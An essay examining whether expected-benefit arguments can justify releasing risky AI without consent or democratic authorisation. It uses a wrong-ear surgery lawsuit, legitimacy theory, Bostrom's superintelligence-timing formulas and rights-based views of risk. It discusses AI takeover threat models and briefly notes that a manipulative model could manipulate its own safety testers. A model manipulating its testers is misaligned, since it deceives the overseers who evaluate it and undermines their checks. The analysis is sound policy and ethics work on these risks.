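# Net-benefit arguments and procedural legitimacy in justifying risky AI deployment

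## Two questions about a risky deployment

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems say that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they continue to release new systems. Anthropic warned prospective investors in 2026 that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The usual defence of such releases is the net-benefit argument that their expected benefits, summed over everyone affected, exceed their expected harms. Critics reply that a decision that puts everyone at risk also needs procedural legitimacy, which a decision has when the right people made it in the right way, whether or not it turns out well.

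The dispute is active in late 2026 because both the warnings and the promises have become more emphatic. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI models on people's ratings of their answers, told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge on Earth, and that people who wanted to stop them could not. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as adding that many people would quite likely die. Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and lists faster science, new businesses, treatments for diseases and stronger national security among the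 gains. It also proposes limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

These two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a technology can cure diseases and also carry a serious chance of a takeover. Whether the cures are worth the risk is still an open question, and who is entitled to decide that is a separate one.

### An operation on the wrong ear

An old lawsuit shows how the answers to the two questions can differ. Anna Mohr consulted Cornelius Williams, an ear specialist in St. Paul, Minnesota, about her right ear. He found a perforated eardrum and a large polyp, and she agreed to an operation on that ear. Once she was unconscious, he examined her left ear properly for the first time and found it in worse condition, with diseased and dead bone. The right ear was better than he had expected, so he operated on the left one instead.

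Mohr sued for assault and battery. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), Judge Brown of the Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that Williams had operated skilfully and that the operation was generally beneficial. He held that it was still unlawful if Mohr had not consented and nothing in the circumstances excused the lack of consent. The benefit affected only how much money she could recover. A later legal note, *Surgeon's Liability for Operation Without the Patient's Consent*, likewise says that, as a general rule, the surgeon owes substantial damages even if the operation succeeded and greatly helped the patient.

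Brown allowed an exception for emergencies. If an unconscious patient will lose life or limb without prompt treatment, the law implies consent. Williams relied on this at the retrial, where the jury awarded Mohr $3,500. The trial judge overrode the verdict, apparently because he thought there had been an emergency, and the Supreme Court reversed him. Lewis (1906) observed in *Mohr v. Williams* that Williams had noticed an obstruction in the left ear and then done nothing for nearly three weeks to find out its real condition. An AI developer who says there is no time to ask anybody can similarly be asked how long it has known the problem was coming.

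There is a further wrinkle. Mohr denied that she had benefited at all: she claimed that the operation had greatly impaired her hearing. Whether something counts as a benefit can itself depend on whom you ask, which is one reason to ask beforehand. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has also compared building superintelligence to surgery, on a patient who will otherwise die, but his comparison bears on whether the operation is a good bet and leaves the consent form aside.)

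### Justification and legitimacy

Simmons (1999) drew the distinction for governments in *Justification and Legitimacy*. Justifying a state means showing that it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. Showing that it is legitimate, on the view he takes from John Locke, means showing that the particular people it rules have consented to it, which gives it a right to impose duties on them. He compares the state to a business, which can be efficient and useful and treat its willing clients impeccably without gaining a right to have you as a client.

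The argument applies only partly to AI, since a developer in effect claims a freedom to expose people to risk, not a right to command them. But that arguably makes its position harder to defend than that of Simmons's business. Locke let people set up institutions without asking outsiders "because it injures not the freedom of the rest". Unlike an ordinary insurance company, a company whose product might end up running the world affects people who aren't its customers, and its customers' enthusiasm doesn't justify that.

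Some philosophers reject the separation. Immanuel Kant, as Simmons reads him, argued that nobody's rights are secure without a state, so everyone has a duty to join one and obey it. This bases the state's authority on its necessity, whereas Locke bases it on consent. Simmons answers that Kant's argument establishes at most a duty to live under some state, and doesn't explain why the one you happen to live in may command you. The claim that somebody has to build safe superintelligence has a similar gap. Perhaps somebody does, but it takes another argument to show that a particular company may do so this year.

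Joseph Raz bases authority on usefulness in a different way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he holds that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves. By that test, a developer with excellent judgement might earn some standing through competence alone, but it would have to show that its judgement was better, and better for the people exposed to the risk.

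Legitimacy is also different from popularity. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call a government legitimate if its subjects believe that it is. Simmons objects that people often come to believe in the authority of whoever holds power over them, and that on this view a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrinating its subjects. Similarly, a chatbot's popularity does not show that deploying it was legitimate.

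With the two questions apart, there are four possible combinations. The examples here are all invented.

| | Those exposed, or a body acting for them, authorised it | Nobody outside the company authorised it |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected benefits exceed expected harms** | A legislature licenses a drug-design model after public hearings. Its expected saving of lives is large. | The company releases the drug-design model a month before the hearings, because its own analysts are sure of the gain. |
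| **Expected harms exceed expected benefits** | Voters approve an AI system to run the power grid. It saves a little money and adds a serious risk of long blackouts. | To beat a rival by a few weeks, a company lets an untested agent run its servers unsupervised and tells no one. |

The early release of the drug model raises the same problem as Williams's operation. Someone who cares only about net benefit will say that people will die if the release is delayed by a month, but anyone who thinks permission is required will call the release wrong even if every patient recovers.

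The power grid example is a problem for the view that permission is enough, because a vote in favour of the system doesn't make it a good idea. Philosophers also disagree about what the vote achieves. According to the encyclopedia, John Rawls thinks a decision can be legitimate without being just. Simmons reads Locke as holding that consent to an immoral arrangement doesn't bind anyone, so a state must be justified *and* have its subjects' consent. A person can therefore think permission is necessary for a risky deployment without thinking it is sufficient.

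### Working out whether a risk is worth taking

Net-benefit arguments usually rest on expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Suppose that a release has a 99% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 1% chance of killing 50,000 people. Its expected value is

0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 50,000 = 990 − 500 = 490 lives saved.

If the chance of disaster is 2% instead of 1%, the sum becomes 980 − 1,000, an expected loss of 20 lives. A difference of one percentage point changes the expected result from a gain to a loss, and nobody knows the risks of advanced AI that precisely.

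Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. At that scale, even tiny probabilities matter a great deal. The mathematician Olle Häggström calculates that if a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, declines to treat that number as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large harms.

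The expected number of deaths also depends on which people are counted. With Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> potential future people, the same one-in-a-million chance gives ten billion expected deaths. On a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on particular people (here, people alive today), the figure stays at 8,000.

All of these calculations need a probability. Under deep uncertainty, informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, the possible outcomes or the model that links actions to outcomes. AI looks like a case of this. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, called a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Christiano's estimate is also about 10%, but it is for a takeover in the next year alone, as Constantin (2026)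 reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. A company deciding whether to release a particular model would need the probability that releasing it leads to disaster, which neither estimate provides.

A net-benefit argument also depends on which harms are counted. In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that the world should accept some risks because the benefits of AI far outweigh them. Revell (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* that the risks he meant were misuse, scams and hacks. Altman may well be right about scams, but his argument doesn't answer Christiano.

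Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may set out their reasoning in a risk-benefit determination. This is a written judgement on whether the benefits of a developer's models justify the risks. The developer may count only marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what would exist anyway because of other developers. This can change the answer, because if rivals are about to release something equally dangerous, one company's marginal risk may be close to zero while the total risk stays high, and each rival can make the same argument.

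Another question is when the risk begins. Deployment can be external, where outside customers use the model, or internal, where the company that built it does. Häggström points out that even safety testing requires internal deployment, to the people who run the tests. A model skilled at manipulation could manipulate those testers, so permission given at launch would come after some people had already been exposed to the risk.

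### What would count as permission

Häggström imagines a taxi driver at a rising drawbridge who asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save them five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but at least the driver asked them. Häggström writes that Altman has asked very few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model may put at risk.

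It is obvious how to ask the people in a taxi for their consent, but when a whole population is affected, a call for a proper procedure can mean at least five different things. A developer can satisfy one of them while ignoring the others.

The most demanding standard is **individual consent**. Informed consent is voluntary permission from a person who understands the risk and is free to refuse, and it is a basic requirement in medical research. It becomes unworkable when applied to everyone on Earth. Häggström, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, points out that giving each person a veto would block every project that affects many people, but without a veto there is no informed consent.

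**Independent review** is a weaker requirement, under which someone without a stake in the outcome must check the developer's reasoning. Williams could claim a version of this, since he called over another doctor in the operating room, who agreed with his diagnosis. Lewis discounted this, noting that the doctor was not an expert in ear diseases and had only felt for dead bone with a probe at Williams's request. More importantly, the doctor had no authority to consent on Mohr's behalf, and even an excellent reviewer who improves a decision may have no right to make it.

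**Democratic authorisation** puts the decision to the public or its representatives. It is the main form of collective consent, which is permission given for a whole population by a vote, a representative body or another agreed rule. Häggström thinks this is the right standard for AI, and that it would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In August 2025 he saw neither condition being met. A vote in one country would also leave out most of the people whom a global catastrophe would kill.

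**A right to contest** lets people take objections to a body that can change or stop the decision. Unlike a vote, it can help a minority or a single person. It depends on people knowing what is planned. Mohr had no chance to object because she was under anaesthetic and believed there was nothing wrong with her left ear.

Finally, **accountability afterwards** requires decision-makers to answer for the results, for instance by paying damages or losing office. Mohr could at least go to court. For ordinary harms, this can be a workable substitute for asking first, since the prospect of paying damages makes people careful. It cannot remedy extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

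### Fixed limits

A developer can also decide whether to deploy a model without weighing benefits or asking permission, by using a risk threshold, which is a fixed level of risk it may not exceed. If the limit is one in a million, the developer may not deploy a model with a one in a hundred thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, even if the model would save ten million lives. It may still deploy a frivolous model whose risk is below the limit.

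The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not consider the danger of human extinction a good enough reason to halt AI development if its probability were below 2%, a threshold he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a threshold to each new model separately. If each release carries a 2% risk, and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below one half at the 35th release. With several companies releasing models, they could reach that number quickly.

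A threshold is easier to apply than an expected-value calculation, and harder to argue around when a product looks profitable. But somebody still has to choose the number, and that choice tends to depend on the expected benefits. Aaronson settled on 2% partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström won't name a figure, except to say that it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double digits. When two people differ this much, it matters a lot whose number the company uses. If it uses its own, the people exposed to the risk have had no more say than they would over an expected-value calculation.

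## Formal models of expected benefit

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) turned the net-benefit argument into a series of calculations. Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if the aim is to give people now alive as many good years as possible. The paper was a surprise because he is best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction.

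He starts from the premise that doing nothing is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. He therefore prefers to compare developing it to surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the usual comparison.

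The simplest version of the argument allows only two choices, launching now or never. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. He also assumes that a successful launch would give everyone, permanently, the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate the average person would live another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

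(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* can be as high as 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general formula uses the yearly risk of death before the launch (*m*<sub>0</sub>) and after a successful one (*m*<sub>1</sub>), and the quality of life before (*q*<sub>0</sub>) and after (*q*<sub>1</sub>). Someone with a constant yearly risk *m* can expect to live 1/*m* more years. Life without the launch is therefore worth *q*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub>, and the gamble is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>. The gamble is better if

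*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*q*<sub>1</sub> *m*<sub>0</sub>).

If success adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, the limit drops to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good, the limit rises to 67%.

The 97% risk threshold depends almost entirely on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. When a reader complained about this in the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that he had picked the 1,400 figure "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even if the risk is high.

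### Waiting for a safer launch

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and safety work removes a constant fraction *g* of what remains each year. After *t* years the risk is *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>, where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). Ignoring quality for now, a launch at time *t* gives an expected

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>

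years of life. The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive by then, times the chance that the launch works, times the 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best date:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)],

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. In other words, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) and then launch. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, that level is about 19%. Starting from a risk of 20%, it takes eight months to get there, and starting from 50% it takes 9.4 years. Either way, the "optimal" launch has nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

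The best wait is shorter when safety progress is very fast or very slow. If the initial risk is 50% and halves every year, the best wait is 3.9 years. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting helps so little that deploying immediately is best, even at a 50% risk.

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time, so each row in the table below includes the assumptions of the rows above it. The waiting times are his, and the limits in the second column follow from his formulas.

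| What the model counts | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Wait if risk is 20% and falls 10% a year | Wait if risk is 50% and falls 10% a year | Wait if risk is 50% and falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| 3% yearly discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after success | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None |
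| Risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting, which means valuing a year of life less the further away it is, makes the most difference. At a rate of 3% per year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years and 40 years are worth about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. Even a billion years would be worth only about 33. The headline figure of 97% therefore assumes that people don't discount future years at all.

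Making life after the launch twice as good brings the launch date forward again, but this effect levels off. Even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify launching immediately if the risk were high and falling quickly, because waiting would make people more likely to reach it. If the difference in quality is large enough, discounting brings the date forward instead of delaying it, since impatient people don't want to wait for the better life.

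Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom accounts for this risk aversion by making the value of a life proportional to its discounted length to the power of 0.74, based on studies of how people value extra years. Someone with these preferences refuses the coin flip but accepts if the chance of winning rises to 60%, because 0.6 × 2<sup>0.74</sup> is slightly more than 1. A 40% chance of immediate death seems like a lot to accept for doubling one's remaining life, so this correction is probably too weak. With it, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year is still 20.6% on the best launch date.

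The basic model also overestimates how many people would die during a delay, because it gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, whatever their age. For eight billion people, that means 200 million deaths a year, or about 550,000 a day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites. People have about 40 years left on average, but most are unlikely to die soon. The real death rate is a little under 0.8% a year, and it will rise slowly as the people now alive get older. With that rate in the formula, the best wait for a 20% risk falling by 10% a year is roughly a decade instead of eight months. If the risk starts at 5%, launching immediately is still best.

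### Hurrying, then pausing

In the later models, Bostrom separates the time before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He uses "AGI" loosely for the same kind of system. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help them, and then to slow as they run out of easy problems.

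In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk from launching it falls by 5% a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years and 2% from then on. If launching today would carry a 5% risk, the best pause after AGI arrives is 3.6 months. The best pause is 9.4 months for a risk of 20%, 1.3 years for 50% and 5.7 years for 99%. Many entries in the table are exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, which is when the assumed 70% and 25% rates end. The results mostly reflect this assumed schedule, which nobody has measured.

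If people can also speed up AGI development, the best plan in the same scenario, for a risk of 20% or 50%, is to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on the pause happening. A developer that hurries to AGI and then finds a competitor close behind may have given up years of slow safety work without getting the faster safety work that a pause would allow. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one where the leading developer uses up its lead, but he notes that current leads are only a few months and that it is unclear who is ahead.

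He also considers what happens if death rates change before the launch. If medicine brought them down to 1 in 1,400 without superintelligence, a longer delay would be easier to justify. With AGI available immediately and a 50% risk, the pause increases from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%. A commenter objected that Bostrom works out the consequences of such a breakthrough but never estimates how likely it is, so the main results in effect assume that it won't happen. The objection seems fair, especially as weaker AI systems might produce such a breakthrough.

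The last model adds safety tests. The initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. A test takes place each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone therefore passes four times out of five. The best plan is now a rule instead of a fixed date, with launch coming sooner after passes and later after failures.

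In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 1.5 to 3.0 years after AGI and reduces the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, testing brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the results give people enough confidence to stop waiting. Expected utility improves by between 0.06% and 3.6%. Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and weak. He adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

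### Growth against extinction

The benefit Bostrom considers is mostly extra life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) focuses on economic growth instead. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

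As a simplified example, suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and a year of life is currently worth six times what a person consumes in a year. The expected loss from running the AI for another year is then 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. Continuing is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the expected loss equals the gain.

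If each doubling of consumption is equally valuable (logarithmic utility), the planner should stop after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%. If the value of extra consumption falls off faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility), the planner should stop after four and a half years, at an accumulated risk of about 4%. The two cases differ only in how much rich people gain from becoming richer, which economists don't agree on.

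Jones found that the planner should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces mortality, because extra years of life don't lose their value in the way extra money does. He and Robert Hall used the same idea in 2007 to argue that societies spend a growing share of income on health as they get richer. In 2016 Jones used it to argue that the best policy can be to restrain growth or redirect innovation towards safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) used the mechanism to argue nearly the opposite for existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss. In his model, faster growth can help humanity survive by making it rich enough to pay for safety sooner, even if the risk is higher at first.

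The risk a developer can justify therefore depends on the kind of benefit as well as its size. By these calculations, an AI that cures ageing might justify a large risk, but one that mainly makes people richer can justify only a small risk, unless the value of extra money declines very slowly as people get richer.

### Counting future people

So far, extinction has counted only as the loss of the remaining years of people now alive. Bostrom chose this person-affecting view deliberately and left for future work the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later.

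His earlier writing took the impersonal view. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he showed that even very long delays to technological progress can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. The arithmetic is lopsided. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a billion years, then raising its chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of that, or ten million years. Against this, waiting a few decades costs almost nothing. (A later paper of his, which Häggström quotes in *Full speed ahead!*, valued a cut in existential risk of a millionth of a percentage point at a hundred times a million lives or more.)

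The timing formula can be adapted to compare the person-affecting and impersonal views. On the person-affecting view, delay is bad because people die while waiting. On the impersonal view, other people replace them, and delay is bad mainly because something else, such as an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, this figure replaces *m*<sub>0</sub>, and *m*<sub>1</sub> becomes zero on the assumption that success removes all such dangers. With the same assumptions about the technology's risk, switching from the person-affecting to the impersonal view lengthens the best wait from eight months to 29 years for a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, and from no wait to 170 years for a 50% risk falling by 1% a year.

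The impersonal view doesn't always favour delay. The forum post *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* points out that superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks. Delay therefore tends to lower total existential risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks combined. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe and engineered pandemics are very likely could want to hurry for the sake of future generations.

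Most people's views are probably somewhere in between, and one of the commenters under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how much that matters. He re-ran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the wait went from eight months to 11 years. Expected life fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. Every launch date in the table moved back by at least four years, and none was immediate any more. (He also found a misprint: one wait given as 14.3 years should be 31.4, which the formula confirms.)

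This is a serious problem for using the model as advice, because a little concern for the future is enough to change the answer. Oliver Habryka, another commenter, called the person-affecting view "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions and said that people alive now care about humanity's future. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they were benefiting current citizens than as if they were neutral between everyone who might ever live. He is probably right about governments, but there are positions between those extremes, and a 10% sacrifice is far from neutrality. Bostrom also said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete theory, but sees it as one possible part of a more plausible view, worth analysing separately.

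### Who gains most from speed

The best launch date varies even among people alive today. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and may not survive a delay. By his formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years.

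Bostrom then adds a moral argument based on prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. If the old and the poor are worse off and want speed, a prioritarian should want more speed than the basic calculation implies. Poor countries have younger populations, which weakens the argument, but Bostrom says their people still have fewer years left to live on average.

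One objection is that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, so the young have the stronger claim. Bostrom accepts that this view would make the best date significantly later. He rejects it because people's doubts about living past 70 probably come from the illness and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it also suggests that sick people may be less willing to gamble their remaining time than his argument assumes.

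The argument also depends on the old, sick and poor getting the treatments. A commenter imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires live to 1,400. In the basic model this is still a gain, because average remaining life rises by about four and a half hours, even though the other eight billion people would take the risk and get no benefit. Bostrom says that questions about who would benefit, apart from those tied directly to timing, are outside the scope of his paper. A developer that uses the needs of the poor as a reason to move fast can't set those questions aside so easily.

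### A chance of everyone dying, or the certainty of most people dying

The commenter who re-ran the model also noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can stand for the expected fraction of people killed. The formula therefore gives the same score to two different scenarios. In one, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies, and otherwise everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the other, 97% of people are certain to die, and the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years.

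Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous. The commenter argued that the first is even worse for anyone who cares about the future at all, since the second leaves survivors who could have descendants. If that is right, anyone who rejects the mass killing should also reject the gamble.

Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that life expectancy goes up. He said it would be misleading to say the model shows that a 97% risk is "acceptable", because it leaves out a lot that matters. He also gave two reasons to treat the deals differently. Killing a random selection of people may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results are identical. The second deal also leaves some people with vastly more life than others, which egalitarians may dislike even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

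The commenter replied that the problem remains at lower risks. With a 50% risk falling by 5% a year, the best launch under the basic model still has a 32% chance of killing everyone. This has the same value in the model as killing 32% of people for the benefit of the rest. Bostrom's two reasons may explain why the two cases aren't morally equivalent, but neither is part of his formula. If the difference between killing people and letting progress continue matters, a sum of expected life-years can't settle whether a launch is justified. It is also not obvious that a company launching a system it believes might kill everyone is merely letting progress continue.

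The same commenter made a weaker objection, that people who followed the model would postpone the launch forever because each year the optimal wait would still be three years. This is wrong in the basic model, because the risk falls while they wait. After one year the formula gives a wait of two more years, and after two years it gives one more.

Several readers complained that the model allows no outcome worse than death. AI could also leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it. If failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the highest tolerable chance of failure in the simplest model would drop from 97% to about 49%. Bostrom points out that the model also errs in the other direction, because an AI takeover might not kill everyone. The tolerable chance of a takeover could therefore be higher than that of extinction.

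### What people actually want

Häggström's main complaint in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom measures well-being and mostly ignores what people prefer. If you asked the average person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, Häggström doesn't expect them to answer 95%, or 20%, or even 1%. He expects them to ask what you have been smoking. A defender of the model could say that people are confused about their own interests. Häggström calls that paternalism, and he isn't willing to accept it at the price of a 95% chance that everyone dies. (He also objects that the paper never mentions consent.)

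Bostrom thinks people's wishes on each other's behalf roughly cancel out. An old woman might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but they might want an earlier one for her sake. That may be right for relatives who are alive now, but it doesn't cover the wish that humanity continue, or that one's grandchildren have grandchildren. When Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised this in the comments, Bostrom said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in the impersonal analysis he had postponed.

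It is hard to say how strong such wishes are. Another commenter, who supports Bostrom, cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly. The commenter added that people around the world are having fewer children. Neither point shows that people would accept a 20% risk of dying soon for a chance of a very long life. Häggström's imagined answer isn't data either, but it fits the fact that hardly anyone campaigns for 1,000-year lifespans.

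Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, and he lists many ways attempts to delay it could go wrong, such as driving the work underground or into the military, or turning a short pause into a permanent ban. Häggström thinks the disclaimer lets Bostrom disown the conclusions when somebody objects. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and the slogan and forget the assumptions, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. The abstract opens with the surgery comparison and leaves out the disclaimer about policy. The economics blog Marginal Revolution shared the abstract in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

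Kulveit also objected that the comparison gives the patient no say and leaves the decision about surgery to a social planner. Bostrom replied that in his example "the patient presumably gets to make the final decision", and that the calculation is meant to inform that decision. He added that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it.

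## Arguments that a beneficial risk still needs permission

Philosophers of risk have long disagreed about whether good odds are enough to justify endangering people without their consent. Their answers are easier to compare using a single hypothetical case.

Suppose a company is about to release a model without asking anyone's permission. The model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone within days. If it doesn't, its medical discoveries will add one year to every person's life. People have about 40 years left on average, so the risk shortens life expectancy by an average of 0.001 × 40 = 0.04 years, or about 15 days. The expected gain from the discoveries is almost a full year.

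In a second version of the case, everyone bears the same risk but only the richest two billion people get the extra year. The total is still positive, with about 2 billion years of life gained and 320 million lost.

### A right not to be put at risk

Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a chance of violating someone's rights would itself violate them. If any chance counts, it seems that nobody may drive through a town. If only large chances count, there must be a threshold, and Nozick saw no principled way to set one in a tradition in which stealing even a pin violates someone's rights.

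McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts that any chance of harm counts but denies that this makes driving wrong. He argues that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, but that rights aren't absolute. If your neighbour suddenly needs some of your medicine to save her life while you are on holiday, she may take it, but she then owes you compensation. She may not take it if you need it to survive, or if she only wants it for fun.

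Following Judith Jarvis Thomson, McCarthy concludes that you may infringe someone's right without consent if the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on that person. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. A Sunday drive imposes a tiny burden on people near the road, so a little pleasure is enough to justify it. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation imposes such a large burden that normally only consent can justify it.

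In the invented case, each person bears a burden of 15 days and gains about a year. McCarthy says the good must be greater than the burden, "probably much greater", and leaves the ratio to intuition. Here the gain is nearly 25 times the burden, which may well be enough. If so, the company needs nobody's agreement. His theory might even permit the second version, since a neighbour who takes your medicine also benefits at your expense.

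Two other parts of the theory are less favourable to the company. First, McCarthy thinks many people's rights can add up. He imagines a man who could dump a chemical in a pond or a river. Using the pond would give one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, while using the river would give a million people a 1 in 1,000,000 risk each. McCarthy argues that if using the pond is wrong, so is using the river. Each person at the river would face only a tenth of the neighbour's risk, but the expected number of deaths would be 100,000 times higher.

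The second is that even someone who may go ahead without consent should normally ask for it first, unless asking would be "unduly onerous". McCarthy notes that asking gets harder as the number of people grows. But the number of people can't be the only consideration, or a company would have a better excuse for not asking the more people it endangered. Motorists are excused because they would otherwise constantly have to ask strangers about trivial risks. A company making one decision that could kill everybody can reasonably go to much more trouble to ask.

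In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) argues that imposing a risk on someone can be wrong even if no harm results, because it can reduce their autonomy. He compares it to laying a trap on a path. You can no longer safely step there, even if you never try to and never find out about the trap.

The legal scholar Kenneth Simons raised a good counterexample in his 2018 Jotwell review of Oberdiek's later book. A surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. The surgeon has clearly wronged the patient, but the sponge doesn't make any of the patient's choices less safe than the others. The AI risk is more like the sponge than the trap, because it is 1 in 1,000 whether you stay at home or go out. Oberdiek could reply that the release takes away the option of living without that risk. But most people would probably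 object more to the danger of dying than to losing an option.

### A fair share of the benefits

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, also starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks when other considerations override it. The first of several rules he considers permits a risk whenever the benefit outweighs it, whoever gets the benefit. This is the net-benefit argument, and it permits both versions of the release. Hansson finds it implausible because it lets some people bear risks for other people's benefit.

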